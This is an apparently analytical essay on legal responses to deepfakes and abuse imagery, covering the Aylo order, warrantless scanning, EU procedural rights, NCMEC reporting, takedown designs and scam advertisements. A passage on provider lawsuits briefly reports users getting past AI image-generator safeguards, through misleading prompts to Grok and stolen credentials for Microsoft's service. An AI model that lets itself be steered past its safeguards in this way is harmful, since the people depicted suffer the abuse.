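In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah settled their claims that Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, had misled people about how it dealt with child sexual abuse material and non-consensual pornography. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) requires the company to review sexual material before publishing it, partly by comparing it with known abuse images. The order covers computer-generated images, so it can apply to deepfakes.

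The order also treats complainants and uploaders very differently. A person who complains from a verified email address and gives a working link gets the material suspended at once and receives updates on her request. If Aylo decides that an individual's upload is "actual or suspected" abuse, it must take down everything that person has uploaded and ban their accounts within seven days. The clause on bans does not require Aylo to hear from the uploader first.

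Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, argues in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025) that the order will help offenders escape conviction. Her argument runs as follows:

1. The order compels Aylo to search every upload.
2. Aylo therefore acts as the government's agent.
3. Its scans are searches without a warrant.
4. Courts should exclude what the scans find, and any further evidence that the police obtain because of them.

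She also expects trouble for prosecutions unrelated to Aylo, because other platforms may start scanning if they think the FTC expects it, and defendants could then argue that those scans aren't voluntary either. The law firm Perkins Coie did tell every provider at risk of hosting such material to take note of the case.

Some of Pfefferkorn's readers pointed out that the order also makes uploaders tick a box giving up any privacy rights in the material. In Techdirt's *The World’s Most Popular Porn Site Is a Government Agent Now*, she accepts that this might defeat a defendant's objection, though she has doubts. The text by the box doesn't have to include the fact that the government ordered the search, and her colleague Orin Kerr argues that a private contract can't define a person's rights against the state.

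A stronger reply comes from *United States v. Rosenschein* (2025), which the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court covering Utah, decided four months before the settlement. The defendant had uploaded abuse images to an online chatroom that scanned for them. The court held that the chatroom's owner was not a government agent, because it scanned to protect its own business. It added that the defendant would have lost anyway, since nobody can reasonably expect privacy in images they share with strangers in such a chatroom. A person who submits a video to Pornhub for anyone to watch has an even weaker claim to privacy, although the scan takes place before publication. Prosecutors could also argue good faith, as they did against Ackerman. Pfefferkorn is therefore probably right that the order creates needless litigation, but her first prediction that offenders will go free looks too confident. No court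 appears to have ruled yet on evidence from one of Aylo's compulsory scans.

Her argument is much stronger for private storage. In February 2026, Wisconsin's highest court allowed evidence that Google had found by scanning a man's account. The judges relied partly on the federal law's statement that companies don't have to scan, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW holds that ESP was not acting as government agent* (2026). That reason would no longer apply if a law required scanning. West Virginia is nevertheless asking for an order that would make Apple detect abuse material on iCloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026). Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026) reports that the case will stay in state court. People who back up their phones to iCloud aren't sharing the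 files with strangers, so the second part of the *Rosenschein* ruling wouldn't help prosecutors there.

Even when scanning is voluntary, it is unsettled whether police may look at a flagged file without a warrant. Wisconsin's court said yes in *Gasper*. A federal appeals court found in March 2026 that police in Virginia had violated the Fourth Amendment by opening certain files, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Law Week March 2026 Circuit Split Review* (2026). The defendant in *Gasper* has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear his case, and the Court's docket for *Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) listed his petition for discussion on September 28. In a supporting brief, the Project for Privacy & Surveillance Accountability (2026) goes further and treats the existing duty to report as government coercion.

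Excluding evidence affects only the prosecution, so a compulsory scan would still keep an abusive picture off the site. The student's case mostly avoids the conflict, because the classmate found his public post herself and can give it to the police without anyone searching his files.

### Procedure under the Digital Services Act

The European Union requires platforms to provide some procedure themselves. If a large platform removes the performer's photograph in Europe, the Digital Services Act gives her three procedural protections.

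- **A statement of reasons.** The platform must tell her which law or rule it applied, on what facts, whether software played a part, and how she can object.
- **An internal complaint.** She has at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform may not leave the decision to software alone.
- **An outside dispute body.** A national regulator certifies these bodies as independent. They normally have 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to obey.

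She can also go to court. If a platform refuses to remove the student's picture, the classmate can use the same complaint procedure and dispute bodies, which is a significant advantage over American law. Small platforms mostly don't have to offer either one. The photographer may have none of these rights against a chatbot company, because they depend on whether its service counts as hosting.

These safeguards may mean little at the scale at which platforms moderate content. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted 353 million statements of reasons from eight social media platforms in the first 100 days of the EU's public database, or about 3.5 million a day. Nobody can write that many individually. A standard message saying that the performer's photograph broke the rules on intimate images would not tell her that someone had forged her signature, which is the one fact she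 needs to answer the complaint.

Appeals are more manageable. Users filed 165 million in about two years. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 4,300 full-time reviewers across all the platforms, assuming 1,600 working hours a year. The largest companies could afford that. Spending an hour on each would take about 52,000 reviewers, so platforms could realistically have a person review each appeal briefly, but not hold anything like a hearing. Even a brief review can be worthwhile, since platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed.

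Procedure can also come too late, since a dispute body that takes 90 days can't help a politician if a platform removes their genuine video a week before an election. The performer would benefit most from a modest reform. The platform could tell her exactly what the complainant alleged, without revealing the complainant's address, and have someone with the power to restore the photograph read her answer.

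### Overseeing the system instead of each case

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that regulators should focus less on individual appeals. Platforms make millions of decisions with software that will always get some wrong. The most important choices come earlier, when a company sets a classifier's threshold or decides how many reviewers to hire. She would regulate those choices, for example by requiring companies to publish their plans, submit to audits and separate the staff who enforce rules from those who lobby governments. Jerry Mashaw similarly argued in 1974 that good quality control would protect more welfare claimants than hearings would.

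In the earlier classifier example, if the network removed all 9,999 lawful posts that were wrongly flagged, and 3% of their owners appealed successfully, only about 300 posts would return. Human checks before removal would also protect the owners who never appeal.

The Digital Services Act also uses this approach. The largest platforms must assess the risks of their services every year, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. This oversight depends on honest information. X's risk reports never mentioned Grok, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

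Kate Klonick replied that Douek was attacking a straw man, and that scholars had understood moderation as a system for years. Daphne Keller's objection, in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024), is more troubling. She compares the new laws to the compliance rules for banks, and fears that platforms will concentrate on whatever auditors can count and become more alike. Officials who supervise a platform's "systems" may also find it easy to press for the removal of lawful posts without ordering it. Pfefferkorn sees this danger in the Aylo settlement, and argues in Techdirt's *The FTC’s Settlement With Aylo* that the agency is using platforms' own moderation policies against them.

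Even if Google rarely makes such mistakes, the San Francisco father needed someone to look at his case. Audits are better for finding errors that nobody reports, but they can't replace an appeal when a company closes an account that a person depends on.

### Prosecution by the same standard

Criminal courts offer far more protection than any platform, but most defendants never have a trial. The Pew Research Center found that about 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in the 2022 fiscal year and only 2.3% went to trial. Prosecutors are allowed to put heavy pressure on defendants to plead guilty. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld a life sentence for Paul Hayes, who had forged a cheque for $88.30. He had turned down an offer of five years after the prosecutor warned that he would otherwise be charged as a repeat offender. A student with a real defence, such as evidence that his classmate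 consented, might still plead guilty if losing at trial could mean years in prison.

Selective prosecution is hard to prove. A defendant who claims that prosecutors singled him out because of his race has to show that they did not prosecute people of other races in similar situations. Under a 1996 Supreme Court ruling, he needs some evidence of this before he can see their files. It would therefore be hard to stop a government from charging only the people who made deepfakes of its friends.

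Courts can strike down an offence that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. The Take It Down Act's exception for matters of public concern is unclear enough to worry someone who draws a realistic nude caricature of a senator. If prosecuted, he can argue the point before a judge, but a platform deciding on a removal request doesn't have to listen to him.

Broad offences can also catch the wrong person. In 2019 Maryland's highest court upheld a finding that a 16-year-old girl had distributed child pornography. She had sent two friends a video of herself in a consensual sexual act, and it later spread around her school.

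Children used to have little protection in juvenile courts. In 1964 Arizona officials took 15-year-old Gerald Gault into custody over a lewd telephone call to a neighbour. The neighbour never appeared in court, and a judge sent Gault to a state institution for up to six years. An adult would have faced at most two months in jail for the same offence. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1967 and gave children in such cases the right to be notified of the charges, have a lawyer and question witnesses.

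Those rights don't prevent punishment before a verdict. In Korea, a school reportedly ordered a student accused of making deepfakes to transfer before any court had heard his case. A finding of guilt can also still affect a child in adulthood, since some juvenile records don't stay sealed and some American states put children on sex offender registers. A 14-year-old wrongly banned by a social network gets almost no procedure, but he can usually recover from the ban much more easily than from a wrongful finding in juvenile court.

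## How can gatekeeper duties and public enforcement be combined?

A criminal court can hear both sides of the student's case, but the case may never reach court unless companies help. If he posted the picture from an anonymous account, the police need the social network to tell them which email address and internet connection he used. If he wiped his phone, the app's logs may be the only record of the photograph he uploaded and what he asked the app to make.

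Companies also need courts to settle facts that moderators can't, such as whether a classmate consented to a picture or whether a businessman stole from his partners. Once a judge has ruled on a picture, a social network can block identical copies without making its own judgment.

### The duty to report child abuse material

The American system for reporting child sexual abuse material is the largest working combination of gatekeeper duties and public enforcement. If the classmate were sixteen, the student's picture would go through it roughly as follows.

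1. A complaint, a moderator or a voluntary software scan makes the social network aware of the picture.
2. The network must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) and keep the evidence for a year. A very large company that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time.
3. NCMEC checks whether it has seen the picture before, tries to work out where the offence happened and flags any sign that a child is in immediate danger.
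4. It makes the report available to the police, in the United States usually to one of 61 regional task forces.
5. The police use a subpoena to identify the account holder and, if the case looks strong enough, get a warrant to search his devices.

The company has to recognise the picture but doesn't have to decide whether anyone is guilty. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which the public sent only about 170,000. Just over 300 companies sent the rest, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the reports. Most reports (77%) concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC marked about 53,000 reports, or one in 400, as urgent.

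About 1.5 million of the reports, or 7%, had some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 in 2024. The breakdown in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* suggests that this increase does not reflect a surge in AI-generated abuse.

| What the AI-related reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services' reports, with nothing the police could act on | 1.1 million |
| Suspected abuse material in other training data | Over 12,000 |
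| Users who put an abuse file into an AI tool, with no text prompt in the report | Over 145,000 |
| Users who uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to generate abuse material | Over 30,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | Over 7,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as sexual chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | Over 133,000 |

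Amazon's reports came from checking training data for its models, which is a useful precaution but gives investigators no suspect or victim to look for. The three rows about users' files and images total about 182,000 reports, less than 1% of the total. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) covers a count by Childlight, a child safety institute, that appears to leave Amazon out. It cautions that reports are not the same as victims or images.

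Many reports lack basic facts, and in more than 10% of those from companies, NCMEC couldn't tell where the offence took place. It says this was true of over half the reports from twelve companies, including Amazon AI Services, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI. This fits the allegation, covered by Michigan Public (2026), that xAI told the authorities too little about the Wyoming suspect. NCMEC says xAI and Amazon improved considerably in early 2026.

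Companies also often fail to flag synthetic images. From 2023 to 2025 they marked about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified 158,000. An officer unaware that an image is synthetic may spend weeks looking for a child who doesn't exist.

Federal law partly explains the gaps, because it lets companies decide most of what a report contains. It punishes companies for failing to report and largely protects them from lawsuits over the reports they make. A company that is unsure whether to report therefore has good reason to do so, but little reason to spend money making the report useful.

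### More reports, same number of officers

In 2024 Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford published a study of this system based on 66 interviews with people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC. Officers said they could not keep up with the reports and often couldn't tell which ones mattered. Of two reports that seemed to contain equally little information, one could lead nowhere and the other to a man abusing a child. Estimates of the share of American reports that ended in an arrest ranged from about 5% to 8%.

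Even that may be too high today. The task forces carried out about 203,000 investigations and made over 12,600 arrests in the 2024 fiscal year. In 2025, NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to individual states. That is more than nine reports per investigation, but the ratio is crude because the years don't match, some investigations don't start with an NCMEC report, and one offender can generate dozens of reports.

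Irish police have to sort through many reports to find the ones they can act on. In 2020 they received 4,192 reports from NCMEC, according to police data obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They confirmed abuse material in about a fifth of them and could act on about a tenth.

Adding reports to a system like this can make it worse. Suppose a task force receives 1,000 reports a month, 50 of which would lead to a child in danger, and has time to investigate 200. If officers can't tell which reports are useful, they will find about 10 of those children. A new reporting duty then adds 1,000 reports, 10 of which would lead to such a child. The officers can still investigate only 200, so they now find about 6 children. In practice officers can do some sorting, so the effect should be smaller. They would gain more from a rule requiring every report to include a location, where the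 company has one, than from a rule that produces more reports.

The same problem would arise if Congress made platforms refer every complaint about an adult's intimate images to the police. In England and Wales, recorded intimate-image offences rose by about a quarter in three years while charges stayed flat. A reporting duty makes sense if legislators also pay for people to read the reports.

### Providers that sue their users

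A model provider can also use its records in its own lawsuit. On July 14, 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man in federal court in Texas. Maruf reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* that the company accuses him of using Grok to turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, in breach of its terms of service, and of writing misleading prompts to get around its safeguards.

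xAI's breach-of-contract suit against a Grok user probably adds little to deterrence. Police had already arrested the man in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Aaj TV's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). A person facing prison is unlikely to be deterred by a contract claim, and if he has no money, xAI will collect nothing. Any damages would go to xAI rather than to the people in the pictures.

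The suit may be more useful to xAI as part of its own defence. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* points out that the company is itself defending claims over the same question in several courts, including the High Court in London. If a judge finds that this user tricked his way past reasonable safeguards, xAI can cite the finding when victims accuse it of having had none. A company in this position will naturally pick defendants whose conduct makes its safeguards look good.

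Suits against commercial offenders are more promising. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to get past the safeguards on its AI service and sold access to others, who made sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, which helped Microsoft identify some of its members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft said it was preparing to refer them to the police. A large company can trace such groups faster than most police forces can, and it has the logs. Suing makes much less sense against the student, whom a subpoena would quickly identify.

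### Four ways to decide what comes down

Filing a police report or a lawsuit does not remove the picture. NCMEC separately asks companies to take down images of children, and in 2025 companies took an average of 2.6 days to do so. For pictures of adults, lawmakers have to choose who decides whether a picture is unlawful and what happens to it in the meantime.

Under Brazil's 2014 internet law, a host platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove that specific post. To speed this up, the law let people use small-claims courts and ask for an urgent order. It made an exception for private nude and sexual images, which a platform had to remove when the person shown complained. It was arguable whether this exception covered fake images.

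In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that the court-order rule was partly unconstitutional because it protected people's rights too weakly. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform is liable for most unlawful content that it leaves up after a complaint. The Court kept the court-order rule for defamation and similar offences, and for private messages. But once a judge has found a defamatory post unlawful, platforms must remove copies when notified. For paid advertisements and posts spread by networks of bots, the Court presumed the platform liable unless it shows that it acted diligently and promptly. For a list of very serious content, including child sexual abuse material and crimes against women, the Court imposed a duty of care. A platform breaches this duty through a systemic failure rather than one missed post.

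Removal on notice, the rule in the US Take It Down Act, is much faster, but in practice it mostly lets the complainant decide.

Britain's Online Safety Act relies mainly on the third design, a duty to run adequate systems. A service must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly once aware of it. Ofcom publishes codes of practice, and a service that follows them counts as complying. Users can complain to the service about a post it left up or took down, but Ofcom doesn't rule on individual posts, and the classmate can't sue the network for breaching these duties.

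This spares Ofcom millions of small disputes and gives a careful network less reason to remove everything doubtful. But a regulator tends to enforce whatever is easiest to prove. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind a nudification site £50,000 for lacking proper age checks, not for anything done to the women whose pictures its customers uploaded.

The fourth design is temporary restriction. The network hides the picture as soon as it receives a credible complaint and tells the student why. If he doesn't object, the picture stays down. If he does, an independent adjudicator decides within, say, three days, and the network must follow the decision.

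Parts of this combination already exist. Germany's NetzDG let social networks send hard cases to an independent panel of lawyers if they agreed to accept its decisions, though the networks used this option sparingly. In New Zealand, a host can protect itself by passing a complaint to the author within 48 hours. If the author objects in time, the post stays up, rather than being restricted, until a court rules. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed film censors to hold back a film only briefly, and only if they had to go to court themselves and get a prompt decision. Temporary restrictions in the US would probably need similar limits.

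The cost depends on how many posters object. If a network receives 10,000 complaints a week, posters contest 3% of them and each decision costs $150, the total is $45,000 a week, or $4.50 per complaint. The low rate of objections under copyright law suggests that 3% may be too high, but posters would object more often if it were cheap and didn't reveal their address to the complainant. An adult performer could show the adjudicator her identity documents in private. The student would have to tell a public body that his classmate had agreed, and making it a crime to lie to the adjudicator would discourage both him and a malicious complainant.

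| Design | Who decides whether the student's picture is illegal | How soon it disappears | Who bears the cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge | Days with an urgent order, otherwise months | The classmate, who has to go to court while people keep sharing it |
| Removal on notice | In effect the classmate, because the network has little reason to refuse | Within 48 hours | Anyone whose lawful picture attracts a false complaint |
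| Duty to run adequate systems | The network; the regulator judges only its systems | Quickly if the systems are good, with no guarantee | Whichever of the two the network gets wrong; the network pays only if its systems were poor |
| Temporary restriction | An independent adjudicator, if the student objects | Within hours, at first for a few days | A truthful poster, who loses those few days, and whoever funds the adjudicator |

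For the student's picture, temporary restriction looks best, with removal on notice close behind. The two rules treat the classmate almost identically, but the difference matters to the performer, whose photograph returns after three days under temporary restriction and may never return under removal on notice. The court-order rule is the worst for this kind of content, and even Brazil never applied it to ordinary intimate images.

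### A political satire

The earlier threshold formula shows why the ranking changes with the content. Let *H* be the harm an unlawful post would do during the three days before a decision, and *V* the value a lawful post would lose if the network hid it for those days. Hiding the post is better when the chance that it is unlawful exceeds *V* / (*V* + *H*). These figures are invented.

| | Fake nude picture | Political satire | Investment advertisement |
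|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in three days if unlawful and visible (*H*) | $12,000 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Value lost in three days if lawful and hidden (*V*) | $50 | $6,000 | $200 |
| Hide it if the chance that it is unlawful exceeds | 0.4% | 75% | 2.2% |

A signed complaint from the woman in a nude picture raises the probability that the picture is unlawful far above 0.4%. But a candidate might complain, a week before an election, about an AI-generated video of him singing about his own tax returns. His complaint would be weak evidence that the video is unlawful, because he has an obvious motive to complain either way. Hiding the video for three days would also destroy much of its value, because few people would care about the song after the vote.

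The satire should therefore stay up until a judge orders otherwise, and Brazil's Supreme Court was probably wise to keep that rule for defamation. It left the country's separate election rules in place. Speed still matters, since the harm from a fake video that deceives voters can't be undone afterwards either. France tried to address this with a 2018 law that lets a court order a platform to stop the spread of false information in the three months before a national election, and requires the court to rule within 48 hours. The Constitutional Council limited such orders to claims that are manifestly false and manifestly likely to distort the vote.

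In the first case, in 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to make Twitter remove a tweet in which the interior minister said protesters had attacked a hospital. The judges refused because they found the tweet exaggerated but not entirely invented. A network facing a fine might well have deleted it.

Courts do not always protect political speech. In 2012 Brazilian police briefly detained the head of Google's Brazilian office because the company had not obeyed a judge's order to remove videos attacking a candidate for mayor. If platforms must remove content only when a court orders it, protection for satire depends on the judges, so the user who posted the content needs a right to be heard and a quick appeal.

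### An investment scam

A platform can't tell by looking whether a video of an actor recommending an investment scheme is fake, but it can ask the actor's agent whether he took part and check whether the financial regulator has licensed the firm. The harm starts with the first viewer who sends money, and victims usually don't realise they have been defrauded until it is too late to complain. An FTC official told Congress that investment scams caused $7.9 billion of the $15.9 billion in fraud losses that Americans reported in 2025, according to American Legal Blogger's summary of the testimony.

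Removal on notice and court proceedings are both too slow for fraudulent advertisements. In the table, hiding an advertisement is worthwhile once the chance of fraud exceeds about 2%. The chance is surely higher than that when an unlicensed advertiser has a new account and a celebrity in its video, even before anyone complains. The best rule is to hold such an advertisement back until the advertiser proves its identity. An honest firm loses a few days' sales, and the platform already has its account and payment record from their commercial relationship. This rule fits well with a duty to run adequate systems and with Brazil's presumption that a platform is liable for paid content unless it was diligent. Verification also helps the police find the advertiser.

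American regulators have been moving slowly in this direction. The FTC's rule against impersonating governments and businesses applies to the scammers themselves. In 2024 the agency proposed extending it to anyone who supplied the means of impersonation while knowing, or having reason to know, that customers would use them for that purpose. This could have covered a company that sells voice cloning. The FTC then decided not to proceed with the extension "at this time".

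The FTC returned to the subject in August 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned that social media companies could face lawsuits and penalties for "burying their head in the sand" about scam advertisers (Miller, 2026). In September it asked for public comment on whether to update its impersonation rule to address the platforms' role (FTC, 2026). The announcement contained no specific proposal, according to *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026), but it focused on how platforms' software decides who sees advertisements.

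In the notice, the agency argued that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk" of scam advertisements. Hua and Spier reason similarly about a platform that collects a fee from every scammer and pays no damages. Truth in Advertising's *Platforms That Profit from Imposter Scams Should Answer for Them* quotes the phrase and supports new duties. The group, which campaigns against deceptive marketing, searched Google for "passport application" and found that the top result was an advertisement for a private company called Gov+. Google's policy is to label such advertisements "Not a government website", but this one had no label. A single search can't show how often that happens, but it suggests that Google already had a workable precaution and applied it unevenly. A duty to run adequate systems is meant to catch that kind of failure.

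Any new American rule would face two difficulties. The present rule covers impersonation of governments and businesses, so a fake endorsement by an actor might fall outside it unless the scammer also posed as a real firm. Platforms would also invoke Section 230, because the advertiser supplied the video. By focusing on optimisation, the FTC may be trying to regulate the platforms' own conduct. Andrew Forrest took the same approach in his case against Meta.

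The European Union is trying a different approach that relies on banks. Under payment rules that negotiators provisionally agreed in November 2025, banks have to refund some fraud victims, and they can recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. A pensioner cheated out of $5,000 is unlikely to sue a social network, but a bank with thousands of such customers can afford to. The bank also has records of where the money went, which the police will need.
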